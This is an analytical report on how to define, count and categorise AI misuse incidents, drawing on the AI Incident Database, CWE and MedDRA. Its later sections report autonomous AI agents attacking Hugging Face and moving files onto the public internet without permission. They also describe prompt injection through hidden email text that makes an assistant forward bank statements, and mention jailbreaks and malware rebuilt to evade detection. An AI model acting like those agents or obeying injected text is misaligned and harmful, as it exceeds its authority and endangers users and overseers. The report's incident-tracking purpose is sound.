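Every CVE record must cite at least one public source, and an authority must reject an identifier if nobody ever discloses the flaw. This rule would exclude a lot of misuse, because providers keep some cases confidential. A misuse scheme would need a way to number those cases, perhaps by publishing only the identifier and a few broad categories.

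### Incidents, issues and variants

The AI Incident Database originally accepted only incidents, meaning alleged harms and near harms. Two years after its launch, its editors had a backlog of reports about risks that had not yet led to any known harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed two more categories, issues and variants. An issue is an alleged harm by an AI system that has not yet happened or that nobody has detected. A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database.

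Their main example is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The editors had at least nine reports about its use on Palestinians but knew of no Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. Under the proposal, the editors could record these reports as an issue. The first known misidentification would be an incident, and later ones would be variants of it. McGregor and colleagues also saw a benefit for regulators. If a company could report an event without conceding that it was an incident, it would have more reason to report first and argue about the classification later.

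Variants exist mainly to save editors work, since every new incident takes time to write up and classify, and a popular chatbot can cause the same kind of harm thousands of times. But variants would distort a count of misuse, because the definition of a variant ignores who was responsible. If two students at different schools use the same app to make fake nudes of their classmates, the second case could count as a variant of the first, and a total that excluded variants would miss the second student. A misuse scheme could avoid this by grouping events as variants only when the same person or group was responsible.

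*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes four kinds of ambiguity that the editors still face even with the new categories: time, repetition, harm spread across society, and missing facts.

Disinformation is particularly hard to divide into incidents because campaigns can run for years without a clear beginning or end. The database has one entry for Russian disinformation in Latin America and another for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The deepfake got its own entry because there was enough reporting about it. Journalists often cover individual fakes as part of a story about a wider campaign, so the number of incidents counted depends partly on how they report them.

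Repetition causes similar trouble. Some reports describe a group of car accidents together without enough detail for the editors to separate them.

Harm to society may leave no identifiable victim. For example, YouTube allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election result. Other facts are unavailable, sometimes permanently, because nobody kept the logs or somebody destroyed them, and even mandatory reporting would not recover those facts.

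### How much has to happen before an event counts

Organizations also need to agree on which events to include. The table applies the main definitions to four versions of a scam. The definitions don't mention refusals by a model, so the entries for the blocked attempt are interpretations.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act and SB 53 | Definition of misuse used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
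| Harm done: a victim pays the scammer | Incident | Incident | Only if the harm is on the law's list | Incident |
| Near miss: a bank stops the payment | Incident | Hazard | No | Incident |
| Blocked attempt: the model refuses to write the messages | Probably an issue at most | Hazard, if harm was plausible | No | Incident |
| Test only: researchers get a model to write the messages | Issue at most | Hazard at most | No | Not an incident |

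The AI Incident Database plans to bring its "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards". That would not settle the treatment of near misses.

A capability that has appeared only in a test is the easiest to exclude. McGregor and colleagues give the example of researchers who fooled machine-learning systems by slightly altering street signs. This was not an incident because nobody had exploited the weakness. A safety tester who gets a model to write malware isn't misusing it either, since the tester doesn't intend any harm. If a criminal types the same request to find out whether the model will comply, that is attempted misuse, so the provider has to work out whether such a request is a safety test or an attempt at misuse.

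Blocked attempts belong in the scheme, but analysts should total them separately. Otherwise, a provider that made its filters stricter would record more blocked attempts and appear to have more misuse. A refusal may be one step in an operation that goes ahead anyway, as the campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently did. If that campaign has its own record, the refused request belongs in that record and is not a second incident.

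The legal thresholds are much higher. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

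California's SB 53 is narrower. Its four kinds of "critical safety incident" all involve death, injury, catastrophic risk or a model that deceives its developer. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

Many ordinary misuse cases fall below both thresholds, such as a refused request to plan a covert campaign, propaganda posts that almost nobody reads, a phishing email that the target deletes, or a scam that takes a small sum from one person.

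Other cases might qualify in the EU but not in California. A fake nude could seriously harm a teenager's health or breach laws that protect fundamental rights. Hackers linked to ShinyHunters broke into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. A European regulator might consider that intrusion a breach of fundamental rights, but SB 53 would not cover it unless it qualified as harm from a catastrophic risk.

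The counting unit can affect whether an event is reportable. If the operator with 40 accounts took $300 from each of the 500 victims, the total loss would be $150,000. A regulator might consider that serious harm to property if it counted as one incident, but probably not if it counted as 500 incidents of $300 each.

The definition of one incident would have mattered even more under an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which set the threshold at death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. A company might have stayed below that threshold by counting one campaign as many small incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm spread across many people as an open problem.

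### An identifier that two providers can share

None of the three providers in the 40-account example can see the whole operation. They would need a way to discover that each has found part of it, and a shared incident number to record it under.

Anthropic's GTG numbers identify actors, while names such as "Date Bait" identify operations. A shared scheme needs both, because one group can run several operations. McGregor and colleagues proposed a format for incident numbers that would work across databases. Each number consists of codes for the issuing organization, the incident and the variant, so AIID:1589.2 would be variant 2 of the AI Incident Database's incident 1589. With a format like this, each provider could number a case immediately and link it to other providers' cases later.

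Providers could find the links by comparing traces the operation leaves, such as website addresses, invented brand names, payment accounts and malware. The "Date Bait" scammers used the names "Klub Romantis" and "LoveCode", along with tracking links and promo codes. Two providers that both found these could suspect a common operator without sharing any conversations. Companies already exchange this kind of information informally. For example, WhatsApp gave OpenAI its lead on the Cambodian network, and OpenAI later shared what it learned with industry partners and the authorities.

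Some traces are personal data. Phone numbers and email addresses may belong to victims, and the daily reports that the "Date Bait" scammers produced with ChatGPT identified their targets. Providers could convert phone numbers into scrambled codes and share only the codes, but simple scrambling is weak protection because anyone who knows the formula can run every possible phone number through it and look for matches. Private set intersection is safer because it lets two companies find which entries they have in common without revealing the rest. It normally finds only exact matches, so it would miss an operator who used different phone numbers and websites with each provider.

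False matches are a risk too. Hackers linked to ShinyHunters stole a key to one victim's AI account and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Matching cases by account holder would have wrongly connected that victim to the attacks.

Shared material doesn't prove that two operations are connected either. OpenAI found that an X account in one covert operation posted images that accounts from another operation had shared earlier, but decided this was not enough to establish a connection. Providers should probably require several independent pieces of evidence before merging two records, and note how strong that evidence is.

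Software could help match published accounts. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) used 3,805 news reports and 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database to train language models to match reports to incidents, a job that editors do by hand. Given a report's title and description, the best model put the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98% of the time, compared with 77% when given only the title.

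However, every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the results don't show how well the software would recognize a new incident. News reports about the same event also tend to mention the same names and places, while two providers' records of one scam might have much less in common.

If the matching worked, the three providers would merge their records of the 40-account operation and keep one number. They could add up the accounts, because each account exists at only one provider, but adding up the victims would count some people more than once, because some would appear in more than one provider's records. For example, if the providers had evidence of 300, 150 and 100 victims, the sum would be 550 even if only 500 people had lost money. The providers would have to estimate the total from overlapping lists.

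## How fine the categories should be

Once organizations agree on what counts as one incident, they have to decide how many categories to sort incidents into. Coarse categories can hide details that defenders need. A bank that hears AI-assisted fraud is rising can do little about it. If it learns that the rise is in romance scams with escalating payments, like "Date Bait", it can look for customers who send larger and larger sums to someone they had never paid before. If the rise is in cloned executives' voices, it should check urgent business transfers.

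Finer categories each contain fewer incidents, which makes it harder to tell a trend from chance. Coders also disagree more, because neighboring categories are more alike. Two coders reading about the Cambodian network that blended romance and investment scams would both choose "fraud", but one might then choose "romance scam" and the other "investment scam".

Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether categories can cover every incident without overlapping and still be fine enough to be informative. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* that existing databases vary so much in their level of detail that combining their data is complicated.

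### How quickly categories run out of cases

Suppose a database records 1,000 misuse incidents a year. Ten equal categories would have 100 incidents each, and 200 categories would have five each. Now suppose the number of incidents in one category doubles the next year.

If incidents occur independently, the standard error of the change (the typical size of chance variation) is about the square root of the sum of the two years' counts. For a rise from 100 to 200, the standard error is √300, or about 17, so the rise is about 5.8 standard errors, far more than chance would produce. For a rise from 5 to 10, the standard error is √15, or about 3.9, so the rise is only about 1.3 standard errors, less than the two or so that analysts usually want before they treat a change as real.

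Fine categories also produce false alarms. If each of the 200 categories had an expected count of five in both years, the actual count would at least double by chance in about 36 of them. With ten categories that each had an expected count of 100, almost certainly none would double.

A doubling from *n* incidents is a change of √(*n*/3) standard errors, so a category needs about 12 incidents a year for a doubling to reach two standard errors. Twelve is a minimum, because misuse incidents are not fully independent. One criminal group may be behind several, and database editors add similar cases in batches.

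Real databases are small by this standard. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2026, including accidents. Spread evenly over 200 categories, they would average about seven per category. In practice, incidents are spread very unevenly. MIT's fraud subdomain has 193, while its subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm has six.

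Small categories can still be useful. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* describes a forerunner of CWE that sorted more than 1,500 vulnerabilities into about 290 types, roughly five each. Five examples may be enough to describe a mistake and teach programmers to avoid it, even if they are too few to show whether the mistake is becoming more common.

### CWE's levels and labels

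CWE contained 956 weaknesses when version 5.0 came out in October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Each weakness belongs to one of four levels, which differ in how specific their entries are. MITRE's *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities* defines the lower three by the number of "dimensions" an entry describes, such as the program's behavior, the resource affected or the programming language.

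| Level | What an entry typically describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A very abstract kind of mistake | Improper control of a resource through its lifetime (CWE-664) |
| Class | One or two dimensions, usually independent of any language or technology | Operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer (CWE-119) |
| Base | Two or three dimensions, enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the mistake | Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) |
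| Variant | Three to five dimensions, often tied to a language or technology | Heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) |

Each entry also has a label showing whether coders may use it for a real vulnerability: allowed, allowed with careful review, discouraged or prohibited. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* asks coders to choose a base or variant whenever possible, and a class only if nothing more precise is accurate; pillars are rarely suitable.

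The labels are meant to stop coders from choosing a broad entry because it is hard to get wrong. For example, "Improper input validation" (CWE-20) fits many flaws, and people often use it when a report contains little detail. It is labeled "discouraged", yet it ranked 18th in the 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses. A misuse scheme could give a similar label to "malicious use", which applies to every misuse incident and so doesn't help an analyst tell one from another.

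MITRE publishes "views" that select or arrange the 956 entries for particular users, so nobody has to work with the whole list at once. One gives software developers about 400 entries in two levels. Another sorts every weakness into 22 groups for people studying trends. The simplified view deliberately includes only about 130 common weaknesses to make it easier to use.

Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government database that adds information to CVE records, normally use the simplified view. If no entry fits, they enter "NVD-CWE-Other", and if the record doesn't contain enough information, they enter "NVD-CWE-noinfo". A misuse scheme should also keep the two separate, because many incidents under "other" would suggest that the list lacks a category, while many under "no information" would suggest that the reports are poor.

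### How the level changes the Top 25

MITRE ranks the 25 most dangerous weaknesses each year. It counts how often each weakness appears in CVE records and averages the severity of the resulting vulnerabilities. It then rescales both figures to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies their product by 100. A weakness therefore has to be both common and serious to rank highly.

Before 2025, MITRE converted every weakness code to its closest ancestor in the simplified view and dropped codes that had no ancestor there, according to its *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025). A heap-based buffer overflow, for instance, counted as an out-of-bounds write (MITRE, 2022). For the 2025 list, which used 39,080 CVE records, MITRE counted the codes without converting them. The number of weaknesses it ranked rose from 128 (*2024 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights*, 2024) to 571 (*2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights*,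 2025).

Broad entries fell in the ranking and narrow ones appeared on it. Ranks 1 to 25 below come from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), and ranks 26 to 40 come from its *2025 “On the Cusp”* (2025).

| Weakness | Level | 2024 rank | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper authentication (CWE-287) | Class | 14 | 31 |
| Improper privilege management (CWE-269) | Class | 15 | 29 |
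| Operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer (CWE-119) | Class | 20 | 39 |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | Base | 2 | 5 |
| Stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121) | Variant | Not ranked | 14 |
| Heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) | Variant | Not ranked | 16 |

Improper privilege management fell out of the CWE Top 25 in 2025, with 219 records. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) calculates that it would have had 633 if the team had also counted records for the more specific weaknesses below it. That total would probably have kept it in the Top 25, so its fall is poor evidence that programmers had become better at managing privileges.

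The new method explains only part of the difference between the two lists. The lists also cover different periods, and coders became more precise. The share of Top 25 codes with a "discouraged" label fell from about 10% to 5%, and MITRE found some reduction even when it used the old method.

The same thing could happen to a ranking of misuse. Suppose a database has 200 fraud incidents and 60 involving fake nudes. Fraud ranks first if it is a single category, but fake nudes rank first if the scheme divides fraud into five types of 40 incidents each. A ranking should therefore compare categories at the same level. MITRE's current list instead ranks one pillar alongside classes, bases and variants.

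Counting both a narrow code and its broader parent for the same flaw can also make the parent seem too common. One numbering authority with 1,884 records in the review often entered both, and the ranking counts every code, so MITRE removed the parent codes. In a misuse scheme, coders could enter only the most precise term and let software add the broader ones.

Precise coding takes work, though. MITRE identified 9,468 records, about a quarter of the total, whose codes were too broad, commonly misused or different from what a keyword search suggested. It asked the 281 authorities that had published these records to check the codes. The 170 that replied gave answers covering 26% of the records. For the first time, the team also used a language model to suggest more precise codes. Reviewers did not always accept its suggestions, but it sometimes seemed to use technical details in linked documents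 that a human analyst would probably have missed.

### MedDRA's hierarchy and standard queries

MedDRA has five levels, and *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* uses hepatitis B to illustrate the top four:

- System organ class: hepatobiliary disorders
- High level group term: hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders
- High level term: hepatic viral infections
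- Preferred term: hepatitis B
- Lowest level term: the wordings that reporters use for a preferred term, including synonyms

MedDRA has 27 system organ classes, according to *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*. Version 24.1 had 25,077 preferred terms, an average of more than 900 per class, according to *Assessment of safety profile of secukinumab in real-world scenario*.

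In an example from *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries*, coders record "L hip pain", "painful right hip" and "hip pain w walking" all as "Pain in hip". The original wording stays in the record, but analysts count the standard term.

A preferred term in MedDRA may belong to several classes. Hepatitis B, for example, is both a liver disorder and an infection. Each term has one primary class, so an analyst who uses only primary classes will count it once. The organization that maintains MedDRA sets the primary class, so coders don't have to choose one for each patient. A misuse scheme could do the same for sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim pays. The term could appear under both extortion and sexual-image abuse, with one marked as primary.

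This rule doesn't resolve cases that need several terms. A patient may have both a rash and a fever, and a criminal network may run both romance and investment scams. The totals for each term will then add up to more than the number of patients or networks. To get the number of networks involved in fraud, software has to count each incident once, however many fraud terms it has.

Some medical conditions don't fit into a single class of the hierarchy. Anaphylactic shock can affect the kidneys, liver, heart and lungs, but a high level term groups only terms from one class. Standardised MedDRA Queries solve this by collecting terms related to one condition from anywhere in the hierarchy. *Patterns of use and impact of standardised MedDRA query analyses* describes them as groups of about 50 to 200 terms, mostly preferred terms. Many queries have a narrow version, with terms that very likely indicate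 the condition, and a broad version that adds terms that might indicate it. An analyst can start with the narrow version and use the broad one if missing a case would be worse than reading irrelevant ones.

Regrouping can make data hard to compare again if every organization does it differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has created its own groups for reviewing clinical trials. *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels* found that many drug companies and regulators group similar side effects on labels one product at a time. They have no agreed rules for which terms belong together, so two companies could code the same reports identically and still publish different totals.

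### Which level works best for finding drug risks

Drug-safety analysts look for "signals", pairs of a drug and an adverse event that appear together more often than expected. A common method is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports about one drug mention hepatitis, compared with 200 of 100,000 reports about all other drugs. The shares are 1% and 0.2%, so the ratio is 5, which would be worth investigating.

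The result depends on which terms count as hepatitis. *Exploitation of semantic methods to cluster pharmacovigilance terms* lists "Hepatitis infectious", "Hepatitis infectious mononucleosis" and "Hepatitis viral" as similar terms that analysts often need to combine. If the ten reports were divided among these three terms, each ratio might still be about 5, but it would be based on only three or four reports. But a group that included every liver problem might hide a rise in hepatitis among many unrelated cases.

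Pearson, Hauben and colleagues (2009), in *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*, tested three levels of grouping: preferred terms, high level terms and standard queries. They used three statistical methods to search FDA reports from 2001 to 2005 for signals involving 26 drugs. For each level, they measured the share of signals that were both new and credible, meaning that the drug's original US prescribing information did not mention the effect but some published evidence supported it. With all three methods, this share was lowest for preferred terms, higher for high level terms and highest for standard queries.

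The result favors grouping, but it doesn't show that broader categories are always better. Because the measure was a share of the signals found, it doesn't show how many real side effects each level missed. Pearson and colleagues also point out that a signal for a group is less medically specific, and that someone has to examine the group's component terms to interpret it.

Later work shows limits to the benefit of grouping. *How to interact with medical terminologies?* reports that grouping terms could increase the number of signals but did not necessarily detect them earlier. The researchers suspected that their groups were too large. *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events* searched medical literature instead of patient reports and found no benefit from groups broader than the target outcomes.

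Another option is to choose a group but run the calculation on each term within it. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* uses this approach on EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects. Its example is a contaminated drug that causes blood clots. Some reports might describe a clot in the liver's portal vein and others an inflamed vein, so a rise in either term could reveal the problem. Misuse analysts could watch every type of fraud this way, although they would have to expect false alarms like the 36 chance doublings above.

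These studies suggest that the best level of detail depends on the question, and that groups work best when their members share a cause. They also support recording the finer term, because analysts can combine precise codes later but can't recover "romance scam" from an incident recorded only as "fraud".

### Coding finely and publishing coarsely

For misuse, the most practical design is to code each incident at the finest level the evidence supports, publish statistics at a coarser level, and let analysts regroup the codes. This design applies to each facet separately. The table uses illustrative terms to show how three levels might look for two cases described earlier, "Date Bait" and the Russian espionage group GTG-20006.

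| Case and facet | Broad term | Middle term | Fine term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Date Bait": method | Fraud | Romance scam | Romance scam with escalating paid "missions" |
| GTG-20006: AI contribution | Help with a computer intrusion | Malware development | Testing and rebuilding malware until security products miss it |

Coders should use a broader term when they lack the evidence to choose a narrower one. A journalist's report might show only that a group used AI to break into computers, and a coder who labeled the incident "malware development" would be guessing.

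The published categories should stay the same for a year, and each should usually contain enough incidents for a doubling to be detectable. Combining several facets reduces the number of incidents in each category as quickly as adding fine categories does. With 1,000 incidents, 20 methods would average 50 incidents each, but 20 methods in each of ten countries would average only five. Separate tables for methods and countries would be better.

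#### Fraud

The AI Incident Database's batch from May to July 2026 had 27 fraud incidents, a rate of 108 a year. Split equally among ten types, that would be about 11 each, just below the minimum of 12. Five types would have about 22 each, and a doubling would then be about 2.7 standard errors. A yearly table with five types of fraud therefore seems reasonable for a public database, while quarterly figures for ten types would mostly reflect chance. A large provider with thousands of cases could publish more detail.

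A bank would still want to know about small categories. It could get the individual cases under "romance scam with escalating payments" from the scheme, even if there were too few to show a trend. Two well-described cases might be enough for the bank's staff to recognize a third.

Fraud also shows why regrouping is useful. Someone studying impersonation would want to combine cloned executives' voices, fake police officers and fake celebrity endorsements, which might be filed under different types of fraud. A standard query could collect them. Its narrow form could include only imitations of a particular real person, and its broad form could add invented people, such as the flirtatious receptionist in "Date Bait". Anyone publishing a total would state the query's name, its version number and which form they used, so that others could repeat the count.

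Coders using fine categories can still disagree about which type a mixed scam belongs to. If one chooses "romance scam" and another "investment scam", the disagreement doesn't affect the total for all fraud. It would affect the broad totals if the two terms belonged to different broad categories. Designers should therefore try to keep terms that coders often confuse under the same parent category.

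#### Cyber misuse

A single category for cyberattacks would combine a beginner who asks a chatbot for a fake login page with a government group whose AI agents rebuild malware, although security teams would defend against the two differently. Security teams also already have a detailed vocabulary in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attackers' techniques, and Anthropic has mapped its cyber cases to it. Fine categories are therefore more practical for cyber misuse than one might expect from the small number of public incidents.

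The published level would still have to be coarse. Six incidents are too few to split into smaller categories and track for trends, and even if the count for the whole subdomain doubled, the increase would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Providers have many more cases and could divide them further.

One objection to fine categories is that publishing them could help attackers. A category for malware that AI agents rebuild until security products no longer detect it would tell other attackers about the method. If one provider reported two such cases, the groups responsible might realize that the provider had noticed them. If it reported none, a group using the method might conclude that the provider couldn't detect it. A category with a single case could also help someone identify the victim.

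This objection is weaker when providers have already disclosed the details. Anthropic has published a description of GTG-20006's method, and OpenAI has published the brand names and advertising keywords in "Date Bait", so precise codes for those cases would reveal little more. The objection is much stronger for confidential cases, especially if the figures are broken down by provider and published soon after detection.

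For those cases, providers could share the fine codes only with security teams that need them and publish a broader term, such as "malware development". They could also combine their figures and release them after a delay. Secrecy would make errors harder to find, but an independent reviewer with access to the fine codes could check a sample and publish the error rate without describing the methods.

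## Borderline and disputed cases

Before coders can choose a specific category, they have to decide whether a case is misuse. A ChatGPT user who asks for code to break into a web server may be a criminal, or a consultant the server's owner hired to test it. A government may use AI to watch protesters under a law that its own parliament passed. If each organization decides such cases for itself, their totals will differ even when they use the same categories.

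### Why coders disagree

People disagree about borderline cases for three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy.

| Source of the dispute | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts | An employee sent money after a phone call from her "boss". Nobody recorded the call, so the caller may have cloned the boss's voice or just imitated it. | More evidence, or a code showing that it is missing |
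| Contested definitions | A startup trained its model on another company's model's answers. Everyone accepts this, but not everyone calls it misuse. | A rule, published with examples |
| Contested values | Police use face recognition to find protesters, as local law allows. Some people consider this harm and others consider it law enforcement. | A neutral description, with both views on record |

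In borderline cases, the unknown fact is often whether anyone used AI or what the user intended. A bank may recognize a theft without knowing whether the thief used AI. A provider can see from its logs that someone used its model, but has to infer why.

A rule helps settle disagreements about definitions, where people already agree on what happened and more evidence wouldn't help. It helps less when the disagreement is about values. For example, a committee could decide that lawful surveillance isn't misuse, but human rights groups would probably keep counting it, and the scheme's incident total would be of little use to them.

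### Two proposals for the boundary

At a workshop in May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presented a working split of AI incidents into two groups. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) calls the first group "AI under attack", which covers attacks that compromise an AI system's security, such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data. The second, "misuse or malfunction", covers harm from the use or failure of an AI system, which could range from help with a bioweapon to invented facts.

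Separating attacks on AI from misuse and malfunction helps in deciding who should respond. NIST plans to update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. But a total for "misuse or malfunction" would combine scams with chatbots' mistakes. The two working definitions also have different thresholds. An attack counts as soon as it "imminently jeopardizes" a system, while misuse counts only if it caused harm. An analyst would therefore include an attempted model theft that was about to succeed, but not a scam that a bank stopped at the last moment.

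At the same workshop, McGregor divided incidents into three groups: security incidents, in which an AI system is the target; misuse, in which someone intends harm; and accidents, in which nobody does. But he added that misuse "maps to security in the presence of guardrails". He considers it a security incident when a model on a provider's servers fulfills a request it isn't supposed to fulfill.

If this guardrail rule replaced the misuse label, almost all of the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic publish would become security incidents, because both companies forbid fraud and espionage. The misuse category would consist mainly of cases involving models that people run on their own computers, and a scam would change category if the scammers switched to such a model. It would be better to keep the misuse label and use the rule to record separately whether a safeguard failed.

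Coders would often need to know the user's intent to apply the rule. ChatGPT can write a flirtatious message for an ordinary user, and the same request from the "Date Bait" scammers was off limits only because of how they planned to use the message.

Companies don't treat every failed guardrail as a security problem. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied how 264 AI companies handle outside reports of flaws. Eleven companies' policies mentioned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and only three of those companies accepted reports about them. Of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a model, ten accepted reports. Of the ten that mentioned model extraction, or copying a model, nine did. Google's explanation was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and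 may be impossible to prevent completely.

These numbers are small and concern bug reports rather than incidents, but the CVE Program takes a similar position. Its current rules normally don't count getting past an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. Filters that try to recognize harmful requests seem to be inherently imperfect methods of this kind.

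### Five test cases

The table applies both proposals, and the definition of misuse used here, to five difficult cases. NIST and McGregor presented only short outlines, so the entries are interpretations.

| Case | NIST | McGregor | Definition used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security research that looks like an attack | Neither group, if the work is authorized and harmless | Security incident if the model should have refused | Not misuse |
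| An agent exceeds its user's instructions | Malfunction | Accident | Not misuse, unless the user meant harm |
| A third party hijacks an agent | Attack on AI | Security incident | Misuse, if the hijacker uses the agent to cause or attempt harm |
| Copying a model by distillation | Attack or misuse, depending on the purpose | Probably a security incident | Depends on what counts as harm |
| Lawful surveillance or persuasion | Misuse, if it causes harm | Misuse, if it is an "intentional harm" | Depends on what counts as harm |

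#### Security research

NIST's working definition of an attack covers only acts "without lawful authority", so it excludes the work of a tester hired by the system's owner. But an AI provider that receives the tester's request for attack code doesn't see the contract. The provider could ask for proof, such as a letter from the owner, and correct the record when the letter arrived.

McGregor's guardrail rule avoids this problem for requests that a provider bans outright. If a provider bans everyone from using its model to write attack code, a coder can record a security incident without knowing who asked or why. However, the incident count would then include requests from testers who did nothing wrong.

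#### An agent that exceeds its instructions

OpenAI has faced this problem itself. In *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, Wheatley (2026) recalls that several of OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the attack only several weeks later, when Hugging Face told the company.

The attack would be a malfunction in NIST's split because AI agents behaved badly. It could also be an attack on AI if it endangered the models on the platform. McGregor's groups also overlap, since an AI platform was the target but apparently no person intended the harm. If nobody directed the agents to attack, it isn't a misuse incident. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a separate framework for reporting "misalignment", in which an AI's goals or actions diverge from what people intended. Its examples included agents that moved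 files onto the public internet without permission. It makes sense to keep such cases out of misuse totals because the remedy is to fix the agent rather than ban a user.

The decision is harder when the user is careless about harm. A salesman might tell an agent to get a competitor's customer list "whatever it takes", and the agent might break into the competitor's network. He didn't ask for a break-in, but he may not have cared whether one happened. The scheme would need a rule for whether "deliberately" covers this. One option is to count the case if the user asked for something plainly wrongful, or noticed the harm and let the agent continue.

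#### A hijacked agent

Suppose an attacker sends an email with hidden text instructing the recipient's AI assistant to forward her bank statements. This is prompt injection, which NIST lists as an attack on AI. NIST groups incidents by whether the AI is the "object" or the "subject", but here it is both, because the attacker hijacks the assistant and then uses it to steal.

CVE's separation of flaws from the attacks that exploit them would help here. Any fixable flaw in the assistant could get a CVE number, and each campaign that exploited it could get a misuse record citing that number. A researcher who demonstrated the trick on her own inbox would create only the CVE record. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which governs the CVE Program, describe a draft guide to when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get CVE numbers. The group that wrote the guide found that most problems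 arise in applications built on AI models rather than in the models themselves.

Coders could borrow terms for types of attack from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft NIST taxonomy by Hamin and colleagues (2026) that is open for comment until December 18, 2026. It covers attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the stage of a system's life cycle at which they attack.

#### Distillation

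In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, often to get similar abilities at a lower cost. Raunak and Cihon classify "model theft" as an attack, but they treat a threat actor who distills an uncensored version of a model as a case of misuse. Two people could therefore copy the same model by the same method and fall into different categories because their purposes differ.

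A startup that distills a model to build a cheaper customer-service bot may break the provider's terms, but the provider bears most of the loss. If lost revenue counted as harm, this would be misuse, and the provider would be classifying an incident in which it was the victim. A misuse scheme should probably record the copying but leave ordinary commercial disputes out of its misuse totals. An uncensored copy wouldn't prove harmful intent by itself, since a safety researcher might want one, but a plan to sell it to scammers would.

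#### Lawful surveillance and persuasion

Raunak and Cihon suggest that NIST might limit the harms it covers, for instance to those affecting national security and public safety. This limit would not settle whether a government's surveillance of its own citizens counts as a harm, because the government would say it was protecting both. McGregor's term "intentional harms" has a similar problem, because coders first have to agree that surveillance harms people.

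One problem with using the law as the test is that a government could remove its surveillance from the misuse totals by legalizing it. Using providers' rules would mean that the same surveillance counts if the police use a model whose provider bans it, but not if they run a model of their own.

Political persuasion is easier to classify in some respects, because coders can record some of the features people object to. A candidate might use a chatbot to write thousands of personalized messages and sign them with her own name, while a covert network might send similar messages from invented voters. A coder in any country could note whether the senders were real people and whether they disclosed who paid them, without deciding how much persuasion is acceptable.

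### How MedDRA separates misuse from similar concepts

Drug-safety coders face a similar problem when a patient takes a medicine in a way that nobody approved. MedDRA's guide for coders, *Points to Consider*, uses three questions to separate the possibilities. Pharma Deutschland, a German drug industry association, reproduces them in a template procedure:

| Who acts? | On purpose? | As treatment? | Concept |
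|---|---|---|---|
| Patient or consumer | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| Patient or consumer | Yes | No | Abuse or addiction |
| Healthcare provider | Yes | Yes | Off-label use |
| Any of them | No | Yes | Medication error |

MedDRA defines misuse as "intentional and inappropriate use of a product other than as prescribed", or outside the authorized product information. For example, a patient misuses a painkiller if she deliberately takes it twice as often as prescribed because she is in pain. Abuse is "intentional non-therapeutic use of a product for a perceived reward", such as taking the painkiller to get high. Knowingly prescribing it for an unapproved condition is off-label use, and dispensing the wrong strength by mistake is a medication error.

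MedDRA's definitions of "misuse" and "abuse" don't carry over to AI because neither requires an intent to hurt anyone. Coders of AI incidents can still use its method, which is to answer short factual questions about intent and purpose instead of choosing between words that sound alike. The questions don't separate abuse from addiction, which have the same three answers, and the guide acknowledges that the concepts overlap and that coders need medical judgment.

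Drug safety also has an outside standard for what counts as proper use. THSTI's *Pharmacovigilance glossary* (2024) defines misuse by reference to the "marketing authorisation", the terms on which a regulator allows a company to sell the drug. The closest equivalent for an AI model is the provider's usage policy, but each provider writes its own and can change it. If a classification scheme depended on these policies, a provider could reduce its count of misuse incidents by permitting more uses.

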